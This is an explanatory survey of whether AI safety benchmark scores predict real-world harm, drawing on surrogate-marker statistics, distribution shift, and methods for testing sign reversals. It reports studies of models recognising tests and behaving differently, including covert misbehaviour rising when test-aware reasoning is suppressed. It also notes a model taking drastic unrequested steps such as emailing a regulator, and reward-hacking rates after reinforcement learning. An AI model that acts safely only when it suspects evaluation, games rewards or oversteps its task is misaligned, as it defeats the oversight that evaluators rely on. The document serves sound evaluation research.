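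Tests of a proxy can also reject a good one. The method of Parast, Cai and Tian compares a random treated person with a random untreated one, and measures how often the treated person has the better outcome and how often the better proxy value. For a good proxy, the two frequencies should be similar. Carlotti and Parast (2026), in *A Bayesian Critique of Rank-Based Methods for Surrogate Marker Evaluation*, show that a perfect proxy can fail this test. Suppose a treatment greatly improves both the outcome and the proxy, each by the same amount in every patient, but smokers start with far worse proxy values. The treated person then has the better outcome almost every time but the better proxy value only about three times in four, because a treated smoker still has a worse value than an untreated non-smoker.

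Carlotti and Parast would instead compare each patient's results with and without treatment. Since only one of these can be observed, the other has to be estimated. AI developers have an advantage because they can give the same request to a model with and without the intervention and compare the answers. They cannot compare a user's later behaviour this way, since each user acts on only one of the answers.

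### Learning from past experiments

A series of past experiments provides more direct evidence. Each experiment becomes one point on a graph of the treatment's effect on the proxy against its effect on the outcome. Hughes and colleagues distinguish *individual-level* surrogates, which correlate with the outcome from person to person, from *trial-level* surrogates, whose response to a treatment predicts the outcome's response. Extra heartbeats were a good individual-level surrogate, but the arrhythmia trial would be a point where the proxy improved and the outcome worsened.

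Trial-level evidence is stronger because random assignment makes the groups in each experiment alike on average, so differences between careful and careless people cannot create the link. The measured effect on the outcome also includes every route by which the treatment works. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* describes treatments that change a surrogate and survival by completely separate routes. A correlation between patients would not show this separation, but a series of experiments can show that the effect on the surrogate does not predict the effect on survival.

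Even a series of experiments can't guarantee that the next treatment will help. Suppose that in 16 past experiments, each extra point on a safety score prevented 0.5 units of harm on average, with a standard deviation of 0.4 between experiments. (For simplicity, assume that each experiment measured its own figure exactly.) The 95% confidence interval for the average is 0.29 to 0.71, well above zero. But the 95% *prediction interval*, the range in which the next experiment's figure should fall, is −0.38 to 1.38. There is about a 12% chance that harm will increase with the score in the next experiment. Hughes and colleagues recommend reporting prediction intervals because the purpose of a surrogate is to predict what happens in a new trial.

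Internet companies can collect far more experiments than medicine can. In an *A/B test*, they show the old version of a product to some users and a new version to others, chosen at random. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, used 307 A/B tests of a recommendation system to build proxies for a long-term outcome that is slow and noisy to measure. They judge a proxy by how well its *measured* effect in a new experiment correlates with the true effect on the outcome:

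quality = true correlation / √(1 + noise variance / variance of true effects on the proxy)

The best proxy therefore depends on the size of the experiment. Suppose proxy A has a true correlation of 0.9 and a noise ratio of 3, while proxy B has a true correlation of 0.6 and a noise ratio of 0.25. B is better, with a quality of 0.54 against A's 0.45. In an experiment ten times as large, both noise ratios fall to a tenth, and A is better, with a quality of 0.79 against B's 0.59.

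In *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics*, Zito, Greaves and colleagues (2025) found that, across more than 300 experiments and 70 metrics, the metrics most sensitive to changes tended to correlate least with the long-term outcome. By combining metrics, they obtained proxies that were eight times as sensitive as the company's main metric and consistently moved in the same direction as that metric.

Chance can make such a record look better than it is. If one group in a test happens to contain more enthusiastic users, both the short-term proxy and the long-term outcome will be higher in that group, even if the new version changed nothing. An error shared by both measures can therefore create a false link, unlike the independent errors in Schultzberg's support-bot example, which weakened a real one. Tripuraneni and colleagues estimate the noise within each experiment and remove it before they compare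 experiments.

Both Google studies also assume that the effects in every experiment come from one common distribution. Tripuraneni and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption, though they found no significant evidence against it when they checked. The assumption is plausible for hundreds of small adjustments to one product, but much less so for a new training method.

### Carrying a proxy to a new population

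Recent methods try to measure how much could go wrong if the link changes. Hsiao, Tian and Parast start with the curves from an old study that relate the score to the average outcome. They generate many altered versions of these curves, apply each to the scores in the new study, and calculate the share in which the treatment turns out to be harmful. They call this share the *resilience probability*, although a low value is reassuring. With only one old study, researchers have to decide for themselves how much the curves may vary.

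Hsiao and Parast's 2026 method uses several completed studies to estimate how much the curve varies between studies. It treats each study's curve as a random departure from a shared average curve, then simulates, say, 500 possible curves for the new study. In the example with 16 experiments, where each curve is a straight line, about 12% of the simulated lines would slope the wrong way. A bigger gain in the score would not reduce this risk, because it would enlarge the harm as well as the benefit. Statisticians often look for a *surrogate threshold effect*, the smallest gain in the proxy that makes harm to the outcome unlikely. This example has no such threshold if the risk must be below 5%.

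A randomised trial shows how treated and untreated groups fare, but not how the same patient would fare with and without treatment. In *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) handle this gap by considering a range of possibilities that fit the data and choosing the way to use the proxy that performs best in the worst case. If the proxy might mislead, their method gives it less weight or ignores it altogether.

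This method applies a proxy to a new population by assuming that people with the same recorded characteristics would respond in the same way there. That assumption would fail for a refusal score if users in the new population had learned how to get around refusals. Hsiao and Parast allow the link between proxy and outcome to change, but only in the ways and by the amounts that past studies suggest. Neither method can protect much against unprecedented kinds of change.

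### How far AI developers have comparable evidence

A developer that tests new versions on live users can build a record, like Google's, of how much each version changed a safety score and how much it changed harm. Schultzberg imagines such a record for a support bot, with an outcome that is easy to count.

Serious harm is much harder to count. If it occurs in one conversation in 100,000, an experiment needs about 35 million conversations with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% reduction. Someone also has to recognise the harm, which often happens outside the conversation. A large company might manage this for common harms, such as bad medical advice, but could hardly do so for a rare catastrophe. Medicine was similarly divided, according to the National Academies. Cardiology came to rely on large trials that measured patient outcomes within a few years of the arrhythmia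 trial, while fields without the resources for such trials continued to argue for surrogates.

Most of the safety studies described so far compare finished models, which differ in many ways besides their safety scores, so a correlation across 32 models doesn't by itself show what changing one of them would do. The filter tests in *A Blind Spot in Alignment* come closer to showing this, because they compared each model with and without the filter. They are good evidence that another filter of the same kind would help against similar requests. They are weaker evidence about training a model to refuse, because that training can also change its answers to requests it doesn't refuse.

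## Whether scores in tests carry over to use

Even good evidence that a filter or a training method reduces harm usually comes from tests, and users' requests differ from test questions. Researchers first studied this problem with image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories, because a classifier's mistakes are easy to count on a second set of pictures.

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared more than 3,000 models' accuracy on pictures like those in their training data with their accuracy on pictures from a different source. Models were often much less accurate on the unfamiliar pictures, but in most cases the two accuracies rose together almost perfectly from one model to the next. For example, 162 models learned to classify satellite images from 2002 to 2013. Their accuracy on images from that period accounted for 98.4% of the variation in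 their accuracy on images from 2016 to 2018 (after a rescaling that stretches the two ends of the percentage scale).

The link was far weaker for images of breast tissue. Among models that were 95% accurate on samples from familiar hospitals, accuracy on samples from a new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. Accuracy at familiar hospitals was nearly useless for choosing between these models, though higher scores there did not predict lower accuracy at the new hospital.

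In *Deconstructing Distributions*, Kaplun, Ghosh and colleagues (2022) assembled a set of pictures on which models with better scores on the standard test, CIFAR-10, did worse. They chose the 1,000 pictures from a larger collection, CINIC-10, and called the set CIFAR-10-Neg. A 20% improvement on CIFAR-10 went with a drop of nearly 20% on CIFAR-10-Neg. An example from another collection suggests how this can happen. A photograph labelled "Dalmatian" also contains a football, which only the more accurate models detect, and it leads them away from the expected label.

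Miller and colleagues, however, had found a nearly perfect positive link on CINIC-10 as a whole. CIFAR-10-Neg shows that the link can reverse, but a developer is unlikely to encounter a dataset made up entirely of such pictures.

### How wrong labels can reverse the link

In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) produced a reversal by changing the training data, without hand-picking the test pictures.

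Suppose a model learns to recognise airports in satellite images, and some of the training labels are wrong. The wrong labels don't match the presence or absence of runways, so if training continues until the model reproduces every label, it has to memorise the wrong ones by giving a little weight to irrelevant details, such as the colour of the soil. On new images from the same regions, these details vary around their usual values and their effects mostly cancel out. In another region, many of them change at once. If the changes happen to favour the wrong answer, their small effects add up and can outweigh the effect of the runways.

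With more training data, the model learns to recognise runways better, so its accuracy in familiar regions rises. But if the same share of labels is wrong, more data also means more wrong labels to memorise, so the model relies on more irrelevant details and its accuracy elsewhere falls. Across models trained on different amounts of data, accuracy in familiar regions and accuracy elsewhere are then negatively correlated.

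An invented example shows how suddenly the errors can outweigh the real evidence. Suppose runways add 1 to the score for "airport", and each irrelevant detail has a weight of 0.05. In the new region, each detail shifts by an average of 1 unit in the wrong direction, with a standard deviation of 1. With 10 details, they lower the score by 0.5 on average, and the model misses 0.08% of airports. With 40, they lower it by 2 on average, and the model misses 99.9%. In the familiar region, where the details average zero, the model with 40 details misses only 0.08%.

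Sanyal and colleagues tested this on real satellite images with more than 400 models. They arranged the training images so that the region gave a misleading clue to the label, and corrupted each label with 50% probability. Among models that reproduced every training label, those with higher accuracy on familiar data tended to have lower accuracy on the new data. The link was positive when the labels were clean. It was also positive, but weaker, when the researchers stopped training early or otherwise kept the models from memorising all the wrong labels.

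Miller and colleagues had found a nearly perfect positive link using the same image collection, so the reversal depended on the damage to the training data. Wrong labels are common in practice, but a 50% chance of corruption is extreme.

### A gap or a reversal

Most of these classifiers did worse on unfamiliar pictures, but only a few experiments made the better models become the worse ones. The same distinction applies to safety. Suppose model A behaves safely in 95% of test cases and model B in 90%. Here are two things that could happen in use:

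| | Safe in tests | Safe in use: a gap | Safe in use: a reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 85% | 70% |
| Model B | 90% | 80% | 85% |

In the first case, both models lose 10 points. A company that chose A would overestimate its safety but still have the safer model. In the second, A loses 25 points and B loses 5, so the company would have chosen the more dangerous model.

A leads by 5 points in tests, so the order changes only if A loses over 5 points more than B in use. Even strong evidence that models behave worse in use therefore doesn't establish a reversal unless it also shows that the models with better test scores lose more. With many models, a few pairs will swap places whenever the link is imperfect, but the link reverses only if the correlation across all the models becomes negative.

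### Models that recognise a test

Language models can also recognize that they are being tested, which is called *evaluation awareness*. If a model behaves more cautiously when it detects signs of a test, its score will overstate how safe it is in use.

In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 37 open-weight models (which anyone can download) to judge whether each of 500 conversations came from a test or from real use. The models came from seven families and had 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. A model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test conversation as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 50%. Twenty-four models beat chance, but the best scored only 71.4%, compared with 81.9% for people in an earlier study.

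Much of this ability was recognizing a format. On a second set of prompts, which included real requests written like benchmark questions and test questions written casually, the best score was 62.2%. Gemma 2 9B, which had scored 67.6% on the conversations, scored 50.8%.

Larger models were only slightly better at spotting tests, gaining about 7 points for each tenfold increase in size. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* reports a much more regular increase with size across 15 models. It measured how well a classifier could separate test prompts from real ones using the model's internal activity, whereas the 7-point figure comes from the models' own answers. Both results can be correct, because Nayan and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.11) between the internal signal and the answers.

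Nayan and colleagues tested whether the belief changes behaviour by giving 35 of the models 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, with and without an added sentence about the situation. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests, 13.2% when told that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when told that the situation was real. Compliance by individual models fell by up to 44.3 points, but only 21 of the 140 combinations of model and wording differed significantly from the plain request.

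These averages do not support Nayan and colleagues' conclusion that test scores overstate how well models behave in use. If models behaved better when they thought they were being graded, they should have complied more when told the situation was real, but they complied slightly less. However, a model may not believe what it is told. Every request was also part of a test, so the study has no data from real use.

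The study's other main result is also easy to overread. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B outright refused 16.5% of tasks presented as real and 10.7% of the same tasks presented as hypothetical. But compliance rose only from 11.2% to 11.4%, because nearly all the lost refusals became ambiguous answers. Across the models, those best at spotting tests were the *least* affected by changes in how a harmful request was framed (ρ = −0.79), even with size held fixed, so a model that can recognise a test does not necessarily behave differently in one.

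### Effects in opposite directions

A ranking would flip only if evaluation awareness affected some models much more than others, or in the opposite direction. There is some evidence that it does. Nayan and colleagues altered the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B to push it towards treating a prompt as a test or as real use. This changed the success rate of harmful requests by 7.5 points, and the model became less safe when pushed towards "test".

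Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to react the other way. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed internal features associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests less and misbehaved more. The talk also describes an Apollo Research experiment in which covert misbehaviour rose when researchers removed test-aware reasoning and fell when they added it.

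Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, likewise found that the effect of test awareness on safety differed between models. *Value Leakage* (2026), however, found a fairly uniform effect on bias. A note saying that the prompt was part of an evaluation reduced bias in the answers of almost all the models that received it.

If tests make one model look safer than it is and another look less safe, their safety ranking could reverse in use. This is an inference, because these experiments only changed what a model seemed to believe during a test. Altering a model's internal activity may also have effects that a model's ordinary suspicion of being tested does not.

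### Does it matter what the model writes?

Some models remark in their written reasoning that a request looks like a test. Researchers disagree about whether such remarks change the answer.

Aranguri and Bloom (2026) sampled models on about 19 benchmarks for *Verbalized Eval Awareness Inflates Measured Safety*, a study by the AI company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute. A second model flagged any response in which the model's reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test. According to *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3*, a forum post that repeated part of the work, about 3% to 6% of responses contained such a remark. Models refused harmful requests 3 to 18 percentage points more often in those responses than in the rest.

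Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) edited the reasoning of open-weight reasoning models and found a different result. Adding or removing remarks about a test had at most small effects on the models' answers, according to the summary in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026).

The gap of 3 to 18 points is a correlation. Some requests look both more harmful and more like a test, so they get more refusals and more remarks even if the remarks have no effect on refusals. The forum post therefore compared responses to the same request. In that comparison, the gap in refusals varied widely during training, with a noisy upward trend during reinforcement learning.

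But Aranguri and Bloom also ran an experiment on Kimi K2.5. They had the model continue its reasoning from just before the remark and from just after it, and found that the remark itself shifted compliance. Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, tried the same method on Qwen3-32B and ran into a problem. When they restarted the reasoning from just before the remark, the model made the same kind of remark again 66% of the time.

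Removing a remark can therefore appear to have little effect even when the remark matters. Suppose a remark raises the chance of refusal by 18 points, but when it is removed, the model makes it again in 66% of attempts. Removing it would then lower the refusal rate by only 0.34 × 18, or about 6 points. This may help explain the small effects that Knecht and colleagues found when they removed remarks, but not the small effects they found when they added them.

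The type of test that a model suspects also matters. Zhuang and Aranguri took 55 harmful requests that often made Qwen3-32B suspicious and sorted its responses by what the model thought the user was testing:

| What the reasoning mentions | Share of requests refused |
|---|---|
| No test | 34.7% |
| A test of the model's abilities | 42.6% |
| A test of the model's safety | 79.8% |

These figures combine different requests. When the researchers compared responses to the same requests, the model complied 57.3% of the time if it suspected a test of ability and 25.2% if it suspected a test of safety. They describe the two suspicions as having opposite effects, but in their table the model refused more often with either suspicion than with neither. They also inserted statements of these suspicions into the model's reasoning, but the paper is inconsistent about whether compliance then rose or fell.

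The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because so few responses contain a remark. Even if 6% of responses do, and each is 18 percentage points more likely to be a refusal, the overall refusal rate rises by only 0.06 × 18, or about 1.1 points. That could change the order of two models with almost equal scores, but hardly the order of models A and B.

Nor would all of this inflation disappear in use, because models also suspect tests where there are none. Donnelly and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-27B voiced a suspicion that someone was evaluating it in 14.0% of its responses to HarmBench, and in 9.5% of its responses to WildChat, a collection of real conversations. (Some WildChat users were probably trying to provoke the model, which may have raised the second figure.)

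*The prompt is the tell, not the reasoning trace*, a forum post, adds weaker evidence on the sceptical side. The researcher first attributed a 22-point effect in Qwen3 to the model's remarks about being tested, but the effect vanished in a new sample for which the researcher had fixed the analysis in advance.

### Recognition without a remark

A model can recognise a test without saying so, so small effects from mentioning a test would not show that recognising one has small effects. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams studied models specially trained to write Python code in a slightly different style during tests. They resampled one model's reasoning until it contained no detectable mention of a test, and the style still appeared 7.0 percentage points more often in tests than in ordinary use. In a smaller model, the remaining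 difference was 65.3 points. Because these models were deliberately trained to change style, the sizes of the differences are weak evidence about ordinary models, but the experiment shows that a model can still behave differently in tests when its reasoning doesn't detectably mention them.

Ordinary models also seem to detect tests without mentioning them. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found that the internal activity of six open-weight models distinguished test prompts from real ones fairly well. But in a test of honesty, the text of at least 93.9% of each model's responses showed no sign of awareness. The internal signal hardly predicted which responses would show one (rank correlation below 0.19 in every model).

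Reading a model's internal activity may not solve the problem either. Donnelly and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3.5-27B to print a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognised a test, and not to discuss testing in its reasoning. They tried three families of methods for reading its internal activity, and none reliably picked out the responses with the sign. The model printed the sign for 99.7% of questions from MMLU, the test of academic knowledge, but for only 5.0% of HarmBench requests and 14.8% of real conversations. Exam questions may be much easier to recognise than safety tests, though the special training could also have produced this pattern.

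According to Donnelly and colleagues, visible reasoning is becoming a less reliable sign of whether a model has recognised a test. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, recognised tests more often than Opus 4.5 when asked afterwards, but mentioned them less often unprompted.

### More realistic tests

If models behave differently because a test looks artificial, evaluators can try to make it look real. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) tried this with Petri, a tool in which one language model invents a situation and plays the user and the environment while the model under test responds. Before each move, the first model drafted several versions, and a copy of the model under test criticised them and chose the one that looked most like real use.

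The improvement was measured by showing each model a transcript of a test and one of real use, then asking which was more realistic. A model that could not tell them apart would choose the test 50% of the time.

| Model | Chose the ordinary test | Chose the improved test | Concerning behaviour in the improved test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | Rose |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | Rose |
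| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | Rose |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | Fell |

The improved tests were still easy to recognise, especially for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. A second technique placed the model inside real coding software such as Claude Code. On coding tasks, this raised the figure from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6, but only from 2% to 3% for Opus 4.8.

The last column is the closest any of these studies comes to a change in ranking, since shifts in opposite directions could change which model looks safest. But Ahlqvist and colleagues attribute the shifts mainly to the content of the tests. In the ordinary tests, GPT-5.5 often took drastic steps nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator about wrongdoing. The realistic tests did not include the situations that prompted this. Sonnet 4.6 refused when the harm was stated openly in a crude test, but more often went along when the harm was part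 of routine work assigned by a plausible employer. Because the two versions in effect tested different things, the opposite shifts are weak evidence that the models had been hiding their behaviour, which the researchers think current models rarely do.

*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that models' awareness of being tested depended on whether the task was plausible, not on how realistic the scenario was, so realistic detail may also be the wrong thing to improve. Removing instructions that told models to reflect on their own thinking eliminated this awareness, even in capable models.

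### Whether any ranking has flipped

None of the studies cited here shows that models which look safer in tests do more harm in use. The reversals they report are between different tests, or between two measures on the same test. Eshuijs and colleagues found that larger models were less exploitative in one setting and more exploitative in the others, but all the users were simulated. Weidener and colleagues' rankings changed when they replaced the overall refusal rate with a measure of refusing the right requests, but both measures came from the same prompts. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) found that an internal harmfulness score ranked successful attacks below failed ones.

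The image researchers could determine whether their classifiers' scores carried over because they had the correct labels for both sets of pictures. Outside researchers can test dozens of language models, but the companies that run those models own most of the records of what they do in use.

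## How to design an evaluation that detects a change of direction

A company with usage records can check a safety score against them before relying on it. Suppose a company wants to build a health assistant and plans to choose among several language models by a safety score, the share of 500 risky medical questions that a model answers safely. It needs to know whether a higher score goes with less harm under all the conditions it expects, or only under some of them.

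### Name the decision and the outcome

The decision determines what each data point should be. This company is choosing between models, so each point is a model with one safety score and one harm rate. If it only wanted to judge small changes to a model it already used, past experiments on that model would be better evidence.

The outcome might be the share of real conversations in which doctors find advice that could injure the user. The doctors should not know which model wrote the advice. This measure of harm also has to be independent of the score. *EvalSafetyGap* warns that if the two share questions or a judge, they share errors, and can agree even when the score is misleading. Because a model can score well by refusing everything, the company should also account for refusals of harmless questions, for instance by using Youden's J.

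Measuring harm in more than one way is useful. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) ranked models for safety under several combinations of benchmark and scorer. Gemma 2 always ranked near the safe end, but one finance model's rank varied by nine places. Ranks varied most in the middle of the ranking, where a company would most need a precise comparison.

The company should also write down which results would make it abandon the score. *Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials* (Tanniou, van der Tweel and colleagues, 2016) describes a trial of the drug clopidogrel in which the benefit varied between three groups of patients. The British agency NICE concluded that the drug helped the whole trial population, while its German counterpart accepted it only for the group that had benefited most.

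### Fix the regimes before seeing the harm data

If the company drew the boundaries between regimes after seeing the results, it could move them until a reversal appeared or vanished. It should therefore choose them in advance:

| What varies | Main regime | Comparison regime | Needs other models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Models below a chosen score on reasoning tests | Models above it | Yes |
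| Optimisation pressure | One answer per question | The highest-scoring of 64 answers | No |
| Setting | Users ask what their symptoms mean | Users want approval for a decision they have made | No |
| How recognisable the test is | Questions in the style of an exam | Questions in the style of real messages | No |

Testing every combination of the four variables would require 16 regimes, which is too many. Changing one variable at a time requires only five, and the same models can serve in most of them. But this design misses a reversal that occurs only when two variables change together. The company could add the combination it most expects to meet, such as a capable model under strong selection. Models within one capability band will still differ in ability, so the company may also need to adjust for those differences.

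The evaluation should cover conditions beyond present use. If the assistant now picks the best of 8 answers, a test that stops at 8 cannot detect a reversal at 20. The sample should also include models more capable than any the company uses today.

A dated plan is more convincing if an outsider holds it. Wang and colleagues wrote down their hypotheses before each stage of their study, but nobody else recorded the dates, and they planned later stages after seeing earlier results. They therefore call all their analyses exploratory. The plan should also say how to treat unusable answers. On one test, the share of usable answers ranged from 38.7% to 100% across models, so Wang and colleagues calculated bounds for each model by counting every unusable answer first as safe and then as a failure.

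### Report each link beside the pooled one

The company can then report the correlation between safety score and harm in each regime and overall. Here are invented results for two levels of capability that have the same averages and the same spread on both measures:

| Models | Number | Correlation of score with harm | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less capable | 16 | −0.50 | −0.80 to −0.01 |
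| More capable | 16 | +0.50 | +0.01 to +0.80 |
| All | 32 | 0.00 | −0.35 to +0.35 |

The score helps the company choose between weaker models but is harmful for choosing between stronger ones. From the pooled figure alone, the company would conclude that the score is useless.

These intervals assume that the models are independent. A more cautious method is to resample whole developers, so that all of a developer's models enter or leave the sample together. Wang and colleagues did this for their correlation of +0.72 between jailbreak resistance and safety on AgentHarm and got an interval of +0.17 to +0.97, whereas the usual formula gives about +0.4 to +0.9.

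### Test for a change of sign

An ordinary interaction test checks whether an effect differs between groups, not whether it reverses. Tanniou and colleagues give an example from a trial of metoprolol in 3,991 people with heart failure. Outside the United States, patients on the drug died at 0.55 times the rate of those on placebo. Among American patients the ratio was 1.05, slightly in the harmful direction, with a confidence interval from 0.71 to 1.56. The interaction test gave p = 0.003, strong evidence that the drug's effect differed. But the American interval includes a substantial benefit, so the trial gives little evidence that the drug harms Americans.

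In 1985, the statisticians Gail and Simon published a test for what they called a *qualitative* interaction, in which the effects have opposite directions. Its null hypothesis is that all the effects have the same direction. One divides each group's effect by its standard error to get a z-score, then adds up the squares separately for the positive and negative effects:

Q₊ = sum of z² over groups with a positive effect

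Q₋ = sum of z² over groups with a negative effect

The test uses only the smaller sum, so strong evidence in one direction cannot make up for weak evidence in the other. With two groups, the p-value is half the ordinary two-sided p-value of the weaker effect. The result is therefore significant at the 5% level only if the two z-scores have opposite signs and both exceed 1.645 in absolute value. For metoprolol, the weaker z-score is 0.24, which gives p ≈ 0.40.

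For a correlation, the z-score is its Fisher-transformed value multiplied by √(n − 3). In the invented results, the correlations of ±0.50 have z-scores of ±1.98, so p ≈ 0.024. Eshuijs and colleagues found a reversal between therapy and advice, with correlations of −0.84 and +0.81 across 11 models, which gives p ≈ 0.001. The test assumes that each group contains different models, but they used the same 11 in both settings. This could at most double the p-value.

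With more groups, the evidence has to be stronger, because it is more likely that at least one group will have the wrong sign by chance. *Test for qualitative interaction by Gail and Simon* (Held, 2024) provides code for the test and an example with four groups, one with a positive effect and three with negative effects. The positive effect has a p-value of about 0.04 by itself, but the test gives a p-value of 0.09. When there are many groups and only one or two reverse, the *range test* in *A comparison of the power of two tests for qualitative interactions* (Piantadosi and Gail, 1993) is more likely to detect the reversal than the Gail-Simon test.

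A company that already trusts the score in its main regime may only want to know whether the score's link to the real outcome reverses in any other regime. It can use a one-sided version of the test, whose null hypothesis is that every effect is in one chosen direction. *The FREQ Procedure*, part of the manual for the statistics program SAS, describes both versions.

Another advantage of testing for a change of sign is that an effect has the same direction whether one measures it as a ratio of risks or as a difference between them. The choice of scale can, however, affect whether a treatment's effect is "equal" in two groups, as Tanniou and colleagues point out.

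### How many models this takes

Suppose the true correlation is −0.5 in one regime and +0.5 in the other. Fisher's transformation turns these into −0.549 and +0.549, which are 1.10 apart. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level, the company needs

n = 3 + 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) / 1.10)² ≈ 16

independent models in each regime. Here 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% chance.

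Sixteen models per regime are enough to show that the correlations differ, but not to show reliably that they have opposite signs. Each z-score has about a 63% chance of passing 1.645, so both pass only about 40% of the time. Gail and Simon's test needs about 31 models per regime for an 80% chance of detecting opposite signs.

| True correlations | Models per regime to detect a difference | Models per regime to detect a change of sign |
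|---|---|---|
| −0.3 and +0.3 | 44 | 91 |
| −0.5 and +0.5 | 16 | 31 |
| −0.7 and +0.7 | 8 | 14 |

The smallest sample sizes are rough. According to the manual for Stata's *power twocorrelations* command, the approximation works for samples as small as 10 but is better above 25. Rank correlations need slightly more models. A strong reversal is much easier to detect than a link that only weakens. In the manual's example, telling a correlation of 0.3 from one of 0.5 takes 277 people per group.

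The company could require the whole 95% interval for the correlation to lie on the good side of zero in each regime where it plans to use the score, because failing to find a reversal is not evidence that the score is safe to use. If the true correlation is −0.5, it would need about 29 models for an 80% chance of meeting that standard.

### When there are too few models

Few companies could test 62 independent models, and models from the same developer provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. Each possible substitute has a drawback.

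*Checkpoints*, copies of a model saved at different points in its training, are plentiful but very similar. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) reports that models in one family had a correlation of 0.90 on one combined score and 0.556 on another. If ten checkpoints were that similar on both safety score and harm, they would provide about as much information as 1.2 independent models in the first case and 2.6 in the second. A company therefore has to estimate the similarity for its own measures. Checkpoints also show how harm changes with the safety score as one model trains, and that relationship may have the opposite sign to the one across finished models.

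Individual responses are even easier to collect. They are the right unit for deciding which of one model's answers to show a user, but thousands of responses from five models are still evidence about only five models. Responses also overlap, because evaluators often write many versions of the same prompt. Keough's 8,830 Gemini responses, for instance, came from only 350 prompts. The earlier formula for effective sample size applies within each cluster of similar responses. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives an example in which responses come in clusters of 25 with a correlation of only 0.1, and 100 of them provide as much information as 29 independent responses.

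Evaluators can easily confuse prompts with responses when they calculate a failure rate. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* cites a published disclosure in which 4 of 328 prompts produced a failure, a rate of 1.2%. The evaluators drew five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all. Dividing the 4 failing prompts by the 1,640 responses would give a rate five times too low.

### Train copies of one model

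Controlled training runs are the most informative substitute. *EvalSafetyGap* proposes a study that varies the amount of one kind of reinforcement learning within a single model family and version, keeping the base model, data and tests as constant as possible. At each level, the researchers would measure both the score that training rewards and an independent safety outcome. They would state in advance which direction they expect and which results would count against that prediction, such as the score and the outcome both improving.

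A company could train eight copies of one model, each with a different random seed, and measure the safety score and harm after 500, 1,000 and 2,000 steps. Suppose the score keeps rising in every copy, while harm falls in all eight up to step 1,000 and rises in all eight afterwards. If the later training had no effect on harm, harm would move in the same direction in all eight copies only 0.8% of the time (2 × ½⁸). Eight runs can be enough because the copies start identical, so differences between developers cannot obscure the effect.

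*EvalSafetyGap* does not carry out this study, and the nearest evidence it cites is a comparison of two related DeepSeek models on a test of reward hacking. DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6% of cases, and R1-Zero, a version with further reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. The difference is suggestive, but two models can't show whether harm first fell and then rose. Even a full study would establish the effect of only one training method on one model family. The survey also warns against using computing power to compare optimisation pressure across unrelated families.

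### Find where best-of-n turns

If the assistant shows users the highest-scoring of n answers, the company needs to know how large n can be before quality falls. HedgeTune, a method from Khalaf and colleagues, estimates this from a single batch of answers, each with a proxy score and a label for its true quality.

HedgeTune first replaces each proxy score with its percentile u, from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest. The winner of n draws has percentile u with probability density n × uⁿ⁻¹. One can therefore calculate the expected quality for any n by reweighting the labelled answers, without drawing new ones. HedgeTune then looks for the n at which expected quality stops rising, by solving

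∫ r(u) × (1 + n log u) × uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0

where r(u) is the average true quality at percentile u and the integral runs from 0 to 1. In the earlier worked example, quality equals the score up to 0.9 and is zero above that. The solution is n ≈ 2.6, which rounds to the correct peak of 3.

The company cannot find this point from the proxy scores alone. If quality in the example kept rising above a score of 0.9 instead of dropping to zero, the proxy scores would be the same. Telling the two cases apart requires labels for high-scoring answers, and a random batch contains few of them. Of 1,000 randomly chosen answers, about 10 are in the top 1%, yet with n = 100, the winner comes from that top 1% in 63% of cases. The company should therefore label extra answers from the top of the range and give each of them less weight in the calculation.

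Khalaf and colleagues also tuned a softer rule, which chooses among the n answers at random but favours those with higher scores. In one test they corrupted the proxy for the top 5% of 60,000 answers. When n was about 50 or more, the tuned rule gave 10% more true reward than always taking the highest-scoring answer.

The suggested sources of true labels are a language model acting as judge or a reward model too expensive for everyday use. This is affordable, but the result then depends on how accurately the judge labels unusually high-scoring answers, where judges are most likely to be wrong. For a health assistant, doctors should label at least some of these answers.

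Quality can change direction more than once, so plotting the whole curve, up to the largest n the company might use, is safer than solving for one turning point. In some of Khalaf and colleagues' runs, quality fell or stayed flat over a wide range of n and then rose suddenly. Plotting the full curve requires no additional labels.

### When to check again

A successful check applies to the conditions the company tested. Some changes call for a new one, though not always for a complete repeat:

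| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
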